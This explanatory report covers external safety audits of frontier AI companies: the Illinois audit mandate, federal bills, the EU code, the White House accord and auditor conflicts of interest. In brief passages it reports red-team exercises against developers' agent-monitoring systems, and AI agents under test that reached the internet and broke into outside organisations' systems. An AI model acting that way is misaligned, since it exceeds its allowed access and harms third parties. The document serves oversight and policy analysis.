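# External Safety Audits of Frontier AI Developers: Auditor Independence and Protection Against Override

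## What an external safety audit is, and how a company can override one

In an external safety audit of an AI company, an outside body checks whether the company's safety claims are true and whether its safety practices meet a stated standard. Other industries have long relied on outside inspectors. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) traces the practice to an 1865 boiler explosion at a German brewery, which killed one person and prompted more than twenty entrepreneurs to found an inspection association. The association grew into the TÜV, whose inspectors now check cars and medical devices.

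AI companies adopted external safety audits late and largely on their own terms. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders get non-public information mostly through one-off contracts that the public rarely sees, and that the developer has much influence over when an assessment happens, what it covers and what is published. The value of an audit therefore depends heavily on whether the company can override it, meaning stop, narrow, edit or set it aside against the auditor's judgment.

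Frontier developers train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Brundage and colleagues set the cutoff at models no more than a year behind the best. Legislators prefer criteria that are easier to measure, such as the computing power used in training and the developer's revenue. A developer's board of directors oversees management and can replace the chief executive. Many developers have also published a safety framework, a document in which the company explains how it assesses catastrophic risk and what it will do to limit it. A February 2025 list in the *Updates* of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, covered frameworks from at least eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Auditors can check a company's conduct against its framework. If the company has promised to run a certain test before every release, an auditor with access to the records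 can find out whether it did.

### Audits and the work that resembles them

At first, people used the word "audit" too loosely. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, a team at the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit, got early access to the model, and it did similar pilot work on Anthropic's Claude. The team became a separate organisation and took the name METR in December 2023. Some readers had taken it for an auditor, so METR clarified that it should not be considered to have audited either model. OpenAI described the GPT-4 work as red teaming. METR's staff had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had neither the right nor the duty to report their findings outside the companies. There was no formal expectation that the findings would inform release decisions. The team's access was also too limited for a proper evaluation. OpenAI let it test several early versions of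 GPT-4 but not the final one, and did not let it fine-tune the model (train it further) to bring out abilities that ordinary prompting might miss.

Red teaming means acting as an attacker to find a system's weaknesses. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and had found several new weaknesses. An auditor would want that result, but would also ask whether the system met a standard and whether OpenAI had described it truthfully.

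An evaluation is narrower than an audit. It tests what a model can do or tends to do, usually by giving the model questions or scenarios and analysing the responses, as METR did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it is very hard to know whether results hold outside the test settings. A test score alone also cannot show what the company did about the result.

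In an internal audit, the company's own employees do the checking. For instance, under an accord that six company heads signed with President Trump in September 2026, each company should have an internal team that checks whether safety controls work and whether colleagues have fixed known problems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In an embedded evaluation, an outside evaluator works inside the developer for a period, with access to internal systems and staff. Anthropic announced the first such partnership, with the consulting firm Accenture, in mid-September 2026. An embedded evaluator may carry out an audit or only run tests.

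### An imagined audit, step by step

Larkfield is an imaginary frontier developer. In its safety framework, it has promised to test every new model for the ability to help someone build a biological weapon, and to hold back any model that crosses a set threshold until safeguards are ready. It now wants an outside auditor to confirm that it kept this promise over the past year.

Larkfield's managers talk to three firms and recommend the one whose reports on other developers were the gentlest. The firm may be honest, but the choice has biased the result before the audit begins. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement partly to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors.

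The two sides then agree on the scope: the questions, models, systems and period that the audit covers. Larkfield's lawyers write "released models" into the contract, which excludes a stronger model that only Larkfield's own engineers use. In a real case, researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI specified the dates in scope, and the last was July 13. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that a later set of agents rediscovered the message board central to the incident, but that they did not look into this because it happened after that date. They also left out OpenAI's own investigation process and its planned remedies. They disclosed all these limits, so the narrow scope did not mislead readers.

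Next, Larkfield has to give the auditor access, and it can do so slowly. The auditor asks for test logs in the first week and receives them in the fifth, but the deadline stays the same. Something similar happened to SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology. According to NPR, OpenAI agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and got four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

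Larkfield also pays the auditor's fee. It could withhold an instalment until it likes the draft, but it will rarely need to, because a small firm that earns much of its income from one developer knows that a harsh report may cost it that income. Koivula and Tlaie think many assessors are small enough to be in that position. Working for free reduces this pressure but doesn't remove all reasons to please developers. METR accepts no fees from AI companies, but it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and the computing power it does not fully pay for give it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

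Halfway through the audit, the auditor finds a failed test that Larkfield's managers left out of their release memo. The next day Larkfield reports a security breach and shuts the auditor's accounts. This is an audit pause, a temporary halt to the auditor's work while the engagement stays in force. (A development pause is a halt to training, testing or releasing a model.) Larkfield's reason could be genuine. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it found signs that its models might have reached the internet during them. No outside audit was under way then, but a similar emergency could interrupt one. Larkfield's contract has no unpause procedure, meaning rules on who decides that the work resumes, on what conditions and by when. Larkfield can therefore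 keep the accounts shut until the model is on sale and the failed test can no longer affect the decision to release it.

Larkfield's board could dismiss the auditor or wait for the contract to run out. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an eight-week investigation of Anthropic's own incidents, which can be extended only if both sides agree. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary, and there is no sign that it will do otherwise. But under terms like these, a company that disliked where an inquiry was heading could end it by letting the contract expire.

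Suppose the auditor finishes anyway and delivers a draft. Redaction, the removal of information before publication, is sometimes justified, because a report on bioweapon tests may contain details too dangerous to publish. Larkfield removes those details, but it also removes the paragraph on the failed test, which it calls commercially confidential. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigators' work. As a safeguard, the investigators could include a short statement at the top of their report saying whether OpenAI had removed anything that mattered to their conclusions. They wrote that it had not, except where they had marked it.

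Larkfield's one remaining option is to publish the report and still release its next model on schedule, since it has made no commitment to act on the findings. Some companies at least have a body that could act on them. OpenAI's safety and security committee can ask for a release to wait until the company meets certain safety conditions, its chair, Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press. He would not say whether the committee had ever used this power, according to Zimo's *On može zaustaviti AI*, a Croatian account of the interview.

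### Open and quiet override

If Larkfield's board openly overrides the audit by voting to stop it, the minutes show the date and which directors a regulator or journalist can ask for reasons. In a quiet override, the company leaves the audit in place but removes what made it useful, by delivering data late, narrowing the scope or letting the contract lapse. The public may still get a report with the auditor's name on it in which every sentence is true, and even the auditor may not notice the override. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and think the best current practice reaches only the lowest. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, so an auditor working at the lowest has little means of knowing that a file is missing.

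It is also hard to tell when a quiet override has happened. SecureBio's lost day may have been a mistake in a crowded release schedule. Consent adds another difficulty, because an override goes against the auditor's judgment, yet auditors sign their contracts voluntarily. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. If he is right, an auditor who agrees to a five-day timetable may do so only because the alternative is no access.

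Companies can also make legitimate requests, however. Brundage and colleagues would give them a structured chance to correct factual errors, and a correction that the auditor accepts on the evidence is not an override. A rough test is whether the auditor could have refused the company's request and still continued the audit, which SecureBio probably could not have done.

### Why the question became urgent in 2026

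Little of this mattered for METR's early pilots, because nobody had promised the public an audit. Over the next three years, outside work gradually became more like an audit. In October 2025, METR published a review of an Anthropic risk report, checking the company's written argument about safety as well as its models. In March 2026, it reported on a three-week exercise in which one of its staff attacked Anthropic's internal monitoring.

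In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents under test had broken into the systems of outside organisations. OpenAI's agents exploited an unknown vulnerability to reach the internet, while Anthropic's models had a connection that the company and an evaluation partner had left open by mistake, according to Reuters' *Claude AI hacked three companies during tests, highlighting growing security risks* (2026). Anthropic's case is the better argument for outside auditors, because the evidence lay in the developer's own files. Neither of the two victims it had managed to contact by the time of its disclosure had noticed anything. Anthropic's first search of those files missed a fourth incident, which its staff found in August while assembling transcripts for METR. In July the company had called the events closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, but after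 a longer review it concluded that the models had reasoned with a bias towards carrying on and had acted recklessly. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing both accounts, but anyone relying only on the July one would have had the wrong number of incidents and a milder explanation of them.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development and promised outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access" to the company's systems, as quoted in LBC's *Tech giants pledge action after AI chief urges slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" without committing his own company, xAI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction correct but the details unfinished, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. Andrew Freedman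 of the non-profit Fathom estimated to NPR that there are a few dozen outside evaluators worldwide. Several experts told the Associated Press, in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), that the companies seemed to be setting the terms of their own oversight shortly before they hoped to sell shares to the public.

Meanwhile, audits were slowly becoming mandatory. In July, Illinois enacted the first state mandate, which requires annual audits from 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). In the White House accord of 29 September, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and OpenAI's president, agreed to work with an independent external auditor and to have a board committee receive the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms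 have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026), but it carries no penalties. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that the signatories left open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply.

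## Where the duty to be audited comes from

When a developer like Larkfield shuts out its auditor, the consequences depend largely on why it hired one. The state may be able to sue if a statute required the audit, but the company risks little more than embarrassment if its chief executive only promised one in a speech. Developers now face both of these duties and several others.

| Source of the duty | Example | What the company must do | Who can act if it does not |
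|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Illinois, from 2028 | Hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted report | The state attorney general, by suing for a fine |
| Regulator's power | The EU's AI Office | Open a model to evaluation on request | The European Commission, by a fine |
| Code of practice | The EU's code for general-purpose AI | Bring in outside evaluators, with two exceptions | The Commission, if the company cannot show in another way that it obeys the law |
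| Private contract | Anthropic's agreement with METR | Whatever the two sides agreed | The other party |
| Public pledge | The White House accord | Nothing that a court would directly enforce | Customers, staff and the press |

### The Illinois Act

The Illinois mandate is part of the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Latham & Watkins gives the date as 7 July, but WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) had already reported the signing on the 6th.

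The audit duty applies to companies that meet two tests. The company must have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), including any later fine-tuning. The company and its affiliates must also have had more than $500 million in combined gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The duty therefore does not cover a start-up with an enormous model but little revenue, or a rich company that builds an equally capable model without exceeding the computing threshold.

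Most of the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first meets both tests, whichever is later. The duty to have a safety framework also starts on 1 January 2028, so an auditor who starts work that January will have almost no past conduct under an Illinois framework to examine.

The Act has no explicit deadline for finishing an audit, either. A company must "annually retain" an auditor, and the publication deadline runs from the day the company receives the report. If Larkfield hands over its test logs a month late, it delays the report, and with it the publication deadline, without missing any date in the Act.

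Illinois requires an auditor to check compliance with Section 10 of the Act. The enrolled text does not require the auditor to test a model, though DLA Piper (2026) describes the requirement as audits of AI models. Section 10 requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework covering ten topics, such as how it sets risk thresholds, protects unreleased models from theft and manages the risks of models it uses only internally. The developer must also publish a report with each new model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction,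 a cyberattack or serious crime by a model that no human is meaningfully supervising, or a model escaping control.

The duty to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours is in Section 15, so an auditor could complete the required work without asking whether the company had reported every incident. This gap is surprising because Anthropic's first search of its own files in 2026 missed one of its four break-ins. Those break-ins might not have met the Act's definition of a critical safety incident, which mostly requires death, injury or other serious harm, but an auditor is well placed to notice when a company interprets such a definition too much in its own favor.

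Illinois also lets each company choose its own risk thresholds. If Larkfield set its bioweapon threshold so high that no model could cross it, and then followed its framework, an auditor could truthfully report that it had complied. The ban on false statements narrows this gap a little. If Larkfield told the public that its model could not help anyone build a weapon, the auditor would have reason to look at the tests behind the claim. However, the ban does not apply to reasonable statements made in good faith.

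The company picks the auditor, which needs no licence from the state but must meet a few conditions. It must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. It must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have standards of that name, but the Act does not specify an equivalent for AI safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result.

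The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything the company has published under the Act. To protect secrets or security, the company may restrict note-taking and copying or require auditors to read documents on its premises. If the company wrongly withholds something, the auditor cannot sue under the Act, which creates no private right of action. The auditor can rely on its contract or complain to the attorney general, the only one who can sue for the Act's main penalties.

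The finished report must state whether the company substantially complied, and describe and explain any material deviations. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have the power to do their jobs. The auditor lists the people who worked on the audit and any conflicts of interest they had, and describes the methods and the kind of information they reviewed, so that a reader can judge how much work supports a clean result. The lead auditor signs the report to certify it.

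Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but it must describe and justify what it removed where those concerns allow. It must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

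The state has no express right to see that full report. If either office asks for access, the company must provide the report "with redactions". However, another clause exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so the Illinois General Assembly evidently expected the state to have one sometimes. A company might hand it over voluntarily, or the attorney general might obtain it during a lawsuit. But an official who suspects that a redaction hides a violation may have to build the case for that lawsuit from the redacted version.

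The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The listed violations include failing to have an audit, publish the report, or follow one's own framework, but not obstructing an auditor. To penalize obstruction, the attorney general would have to argue that an obstructed audit is not the audit the Act requires.

These penalties are small for the companies concerned. At the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue and $3 million is 0.6%. The caps do not rise with the size of the company, so at $10 billion in revenue they come to 0.01% and 0.03%. A company that skipped its audit five years in a row would owe at most $13 million. It might worry more about the lawsuit itself, since customers and investors would learn that it had refused an audit.

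The Act applies a stronger sanction to the disclosure statement, a form that lists a developer's owners, offices and contacts. From 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current statement. The Act does not make the audit a condition of doing any of these things.

### Disclosure without an audit in California and New York

Illinois legislators took most of their text from two earlier laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Neither law requires an audit, and in July 2026 Latham & Watkins found nothing in either comparable to the Illinois audit duty. Instead, a large developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and report with each new model how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer could satisfy the reporting rule by stating that no outsider had tested its latest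 model. California's legislature had earlier passed SB 1047, which would have required annual independent audits from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a growing patchwork of state laws. But all three laws require a developer to comply with its own published framework, as DLA Piper notes. If Larkfield's framework says that an outside auditor will examine every new model before release, skipping the examination breaks the law, even in a state that has no audit requirement.

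The company can still get out of a promise by changing its framework. In Illinois it only has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A cautious legal department might avoid the problem by writing that the company "may" use outside auditors "where appropriate". These laws could discourage companies from promising much, because only a precise promise exposes them to a fine.

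### Proposals in Congress

Pritzker told reporters at the signing that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had already released a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June 2026 for comment before formally introducing it.

The draft would have gone well beyond Illinois. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), large frontier developers would have to hire a licensed auditor every six months and give it full access to records, staff and systems. Noncompliance would carry penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, so a single year-long violation could cost $365 million, more than 120 times Illinois's maximum penalty for a repeat violation. ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill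 seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department would oversee the auditors.

In exchange, states would lose the power to regulate how companies build AI models. This limit on states and the federal audits would both end after three years unless Congress renewed them. If it didn't, states would have to start again after a three-year gap.

In July Obernolte and Trahan turned part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists two more sponsors from each party. The bill would require audits of fewer companies than Illinois does, because only "very large" developers would have to hire a verifier. PolicyRisk, which publishes unofficial summaries of bills, puts the threshold for that category at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in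 spending on AI over the previous 36 months.

But the audit would be much more demanding for those companies. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a federally licensed "independent verification organization" would continually assess whether a company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Larkfield can pass the Illinois audit by following a weak framework, whereas a verifier under the FRONTIER Act could conclude that the framework itself was too weak.

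Whether the remaining risk is acceptable is a more useful question for the public than whether a company ran a promised test, but it is much harder for an auditor to answer. An auditor can check the company's records to see whether it ran the test. Judging the remaining risk depends on uncertain predictions about what a model might do and on a view of how much risk society should bear, so two competent auditors could disagree about the same evidence. A company unhappy with the answer would then have a plausible reason to look for another auditor, so an audit that judges risk also needs stronger protection against override.

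Fathom (2026), which has long promoted this kind of verification, argues that licensing deals with the difficulty better than detailed rules would. Verifiers could improve their methods as the science advanced, and the government could revoke the licence of one whose work proved unreliable. Fathom still wants the bill to give the government more ways to push companies to close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". The bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". A verifier might well find a serious weakness long before the danger meets that definition.

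Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told lawmakers at a roundtable in Washington that the company supports the audit requirement but has not endorsed the whole bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that the company had never before backed a federal mandate of this kind. OpenAI's support weakens the objection that audits are unworkable for developers, though a company can favour audits in general and still fight over access, timing or publication.

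The bill's effect on state law is unsettled. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in several areas, including third-party audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). There could be a dispute over whether Illinois's obligations count as "new", because the state enacted its law before the sponsors introduced the bill but will not require audits until 2028. On 19 November Trahan published a revised summary that would let states keep more protective laws, but a week later she had not published matching bill text. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who will soon chair his party's House caucus, is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, and also wants states to be free to go further.

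The FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced it on 23 July, and the House sent it to two committees that day. Congress had not passed it by late November. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for rules on frontier models, but considers the scope and timing uncertain because a Republican president will still be in office (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

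Illinois has prepared for a federal law by letting its emergency management agency designate federal rules as a substitute for the state's own. A developer that complies with the designated rules then counts as complying with the Illinois Act to that extent. The federal rules must include independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois, so Congress cannot use this route to replace the audits with disclosure alone. Congress could still do that by overriding state law directly.

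### Europe's code and its power to inspect

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold, whatever the company's revenue. But it does not require outside evaluators.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, fills in that detail for the companies that sign it. Signing is voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign still have to show another way that they meet their obligations under the AI Act, so the Code has more force than an ordinary pledge.

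Signatories to the Code commit to having qualified, independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to testing it themselves. One of the Code's two exceptions lets a company skip the independent evaluation if the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model whose risks the company has good reason to consider acceptable. This spares companies from repeating the evaluation for every small update, but it also lets the company make the comparison that determines whether independent evaluation is required.

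The other exception applies when a company cannot find qualified evaluators despite searching early, for example through a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. Companies could need this exception fairly often if Freedman's estimate of a few dozen outside evaluators worldwide is about right. A company that uses either exception has to justify it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, but does not need the office's permission first.

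The Code's outside evaluators test models but do not have to check whether the company followed its safety framework. The AI Office can investigate more widely, and since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to evaluate a model if the company's documents do not establish whether the company is complying with the AI Act, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can demand access to the model, including its source code. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

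A developer does not hire these experts, so it cannot choose them or let their contract lapse. In that respect they are better protected than an Illinois auditor. But the AI Office decides when to use its power and may never examine a particular company, whereas the Illinois audit happens every year, even when nobody suspects a problem. A good system would probably need both, since a routine audit can find evidence that justifies an inspection.

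Federal officials in the United States have relied on agreements with developers to test their models. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The White House also worked on a framework for vetting frontier models before release, but planned to share the details only with selected companies, Forlini reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot judge how demanding a standard a model has to meet to pass.

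### Contracts and pledges

Most outside scrutiny of AI companies is still done under private contracts, such as the one between Anthropic and METR. A court can enforce such a contract, but normally only if a party to it asks.

Contracts matter even when a statute requires the audit. The Illinois Act makes a company hire an auditor, but it leaves the timetable, the size of the fee and the grounds for ending the engagement to the company and the auditor. An auditor who signs a bad contract could meet every condition in the Act and still be easy to dismiss.

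A public pledge is easier to make and to withdraw than a contract. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, raised this problem in a letter to the leaders of the US Senate. They called the companies' recent promises a step forward, but argued that the companies decide how far those promises go. They asked for mandatory, independent audits, with standards set by the government.

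Voluntary arrangements have so far moved faster than the law and sometimes gone further. Anthropic was assembling transcripts for METR in August 2026, well over a year before the first Illinois audit can fall due. The employee-level access that Amodei promised evaluators in September is also broader than the access to "materials" that Illinois law guarantees. But nobody can hold a company to a promise it is free to drop. A law could build on such promises by making them binding.

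### The White House accord

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is the broadest pledge so far, and it marked a change in the administration's view. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that officials had distrusted the groups best placed to review AI models. Many reviewers had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience", but he attended the lunch where the executives agreed to them.

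Under the accord, companies monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and an outside auditor checks that work. The auditor assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Because the company decides what is intended, an auditor could confirm that an alarm goes off when its designers meant it to without asking whether that is too late.

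National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* still finds value in the document. Banks, manufacturers and healthcare companies already use independent audits, and detailed technical rules for AI could soon become obsolete. AI companies also know things about their systems that regulators do not. These are good reasons to have auditors, but they apply equally to mandatory audits, and the accord is voluntary. The article notes that the accord assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance and creates no certification process. The companies will meet regularly to develop safety standards themselves.

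The accord's clause on outside auditors also sets no date for the first audit and no interval between audits, and it gives auditors no right of access. A signatory could hire an auditor once, show it very little and still claim to have complied. The clause does not require anyone to publish the findings. The reports go to a committee of the company's own board, which is responsible for making sure the company fixes any problems. The accord calls this committee independent but does not define the word, and it has no procedure for cases where the committee rejects the auditor's findings or the board ends the audit early.

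The signatories acknowledged that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Each company could give its commitments some legal force without waiting for Congress by adding them, with dates and access terms, to its published safety framework. State law would then require the company to follow them for as long as they remained in the framework.

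## Conflicts of interest in ownership, employment and other business

Accountants distinguish two kinds of independence. An auditor is independent in fact if neither ties to the company nor pressure from it affects the auditor's conclusions. An auditor is independent in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew about the auditor's ties would have no good reason to doubt those conclusions.

An auditor can be independent in fact without appearing independent, or appear independent without being so. Suppose that the sister of Larkfield's auditor runs the company's sales team. The auditor still reports the failed bioweapon test as severely as the evidence warrants. She is independent in fact, but if she had cleared the company, few readers would have believed her. Now suppose that Larkfield replaces her with a man who appears independent because he has no relatives, shares or past jobs there.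 He isn't independent in fact, because he privately hopes that Larkfield will hire him one day, and he describes the failed test as a paperwork problem.

Nobody can inspect an auditor's motives, so rules on conflicts of interest deal with ties that outsiders can check. METR's conflict policy has staff write down any potential conflicts in full and ask whether a reasonable person unconnected with METR would have "materially less trust in the assessment" after reading them. Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes this test in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* and argues that independence ultimately depends on how such an observer would see the evaluator. The observer's view does determine whether an audit can reassure the public, but that reassurance can be mistaken, as it would be with Larkfield's second auditor, who would pass the test.

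### The forum's letter

The AI Evaluator Forum is an industry group of organisations that test and assess AI systems. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei promised to bring evaluators inside Anthropic, it published an open letter on how such arrangements should work. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They set five conditions:

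1. Evaluators should be "meaningfully independent". At a minimum, frontier AI companies should not own or govern them, have "other significant commercial business" with them, or reward them in a way that depends on their findings. Evaluators should keep full editorial control, and disclose and mitigate potential conflicts.
2. Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
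3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak directly to the board and publish their evidence, subject to narrow, time-limited redactions.
4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators should have funding that survives such conclusions.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

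The second condition also helps with conflicts of interest. If Larkfield had embedded three organisations, the man who called the failed test a paperwork problem would have risked the other two contradicting him in public. This works less well if all three have the same reason to please Larkfield.

The first condition is the strictest on business ties, but the signatories did not define "significant". A company could presumably buy $10,000 of software from its evaluator but not run a joint business with it, and many cases between those two are unclear. The signatories wrote that their list was not comprehensive. They named the forum's own standard, AEF-1, as one example of more detailed terms, and added that "far more work will be necessary".

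### What AEF-1 bans and what it only discloses

AEF-1 is a 19-page document with a checklist that evaluators can complete for each evaluation. Some of the organisations it governs helped write it. SecureBio, for example, co-developed the standard and has adopted it.

Section 2.2 requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator", which is narrower than a ban on ownership. If Larkfield bought a tenth of an evaluator's shares and took no board seat, it would probably not control the evaluator. The section also covers only the developer of the system under evaluation, so a rival developer could control the evaluator without breaching it.

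Under section 2.4(3) of AEF-1, an evaluator must disclose a stake that a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator, but can continue the work. Individual evaluators may also own shares in a developer. Brundage and colleagues cite AEF-1 and American accounting rules as standards with requirements on such stakes.

An evaluator completing the checklist states whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". This covers only current employment, so the evaluator doesn't have to disclose that a staff member left the provider a few days earlier.

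An evaluator's pay must not depend on its findings. Evaluators apply this rule in different ways. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs, takes nothing from others, and discloses in its public reports which arrangement applied. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour, generally charges the market rate. It also refuses miscellaneous grants and investments from companies that it evaluates or expects to evaluate, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Without this extra rule, a company could pay a flat fee for an evaluation and later reward a favourable report with a grant.

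Finally, section 2.4 requires evaluators to disclose "potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation", including financial dependence. This is the broadest of these rules, but evaluators have to decide for themselves what is relevant.

AEF-1 therefore bans control by the developer and contingent pay, and handles many other ties through disclosure. Disclosure lets readers decide how far to trust a report, but if one of its authors used to work for the developer, readers still can't tell which sentences, if any, that author softened.

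### Stricter rules for platforms and accountants

European law goes further for a different kind of company. Under Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor must have no conflicts of interest with the company. In particular, it cannot have provided the company with other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and it must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. It cannot perform these audits for the same company for more than ten years in a row, and its fee cannot depend on the result.

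The promise about the following year addresses a problem that AEF-1's employment question misses. An auditor who expects a large consulting contract from a client next month has a reason to be lenient today, even if the client hasn't paid anything yet. The ten-year limit, which stops auditors from growing too comfortable with a client, would not affect AI audits for some time. METR's predecessor tested GPT-4 shortly before its release in 2023, so even the longest of these relationships is still years from the limit.

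Brundage and colleagues propose similar safeguards for AI auditing: a public register of conflicts, strict separation between auditing and consulting, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers in either direction. They also want audit firms to avoid depending on one client for a material share of their revenue. Other industries often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but Brundage and colleagues suspect that AI may need a higher one because there are so few frontier developers. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers, and earned the same from each, would need seven clients to stay under 15% and eleven to stay under 10%, but only six companies signed the White House accord.

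Many experts on frontier AI hold equity in the companies an auditor would examine. Brundage and colleagues think that excluding them all could leave too few qualified auditors, while including them without safeguards would create obvious conflicts of interest. These experts cannot always sell their equity, because many of the companies are private and a former employee may struggle to find a buyer at short notice.

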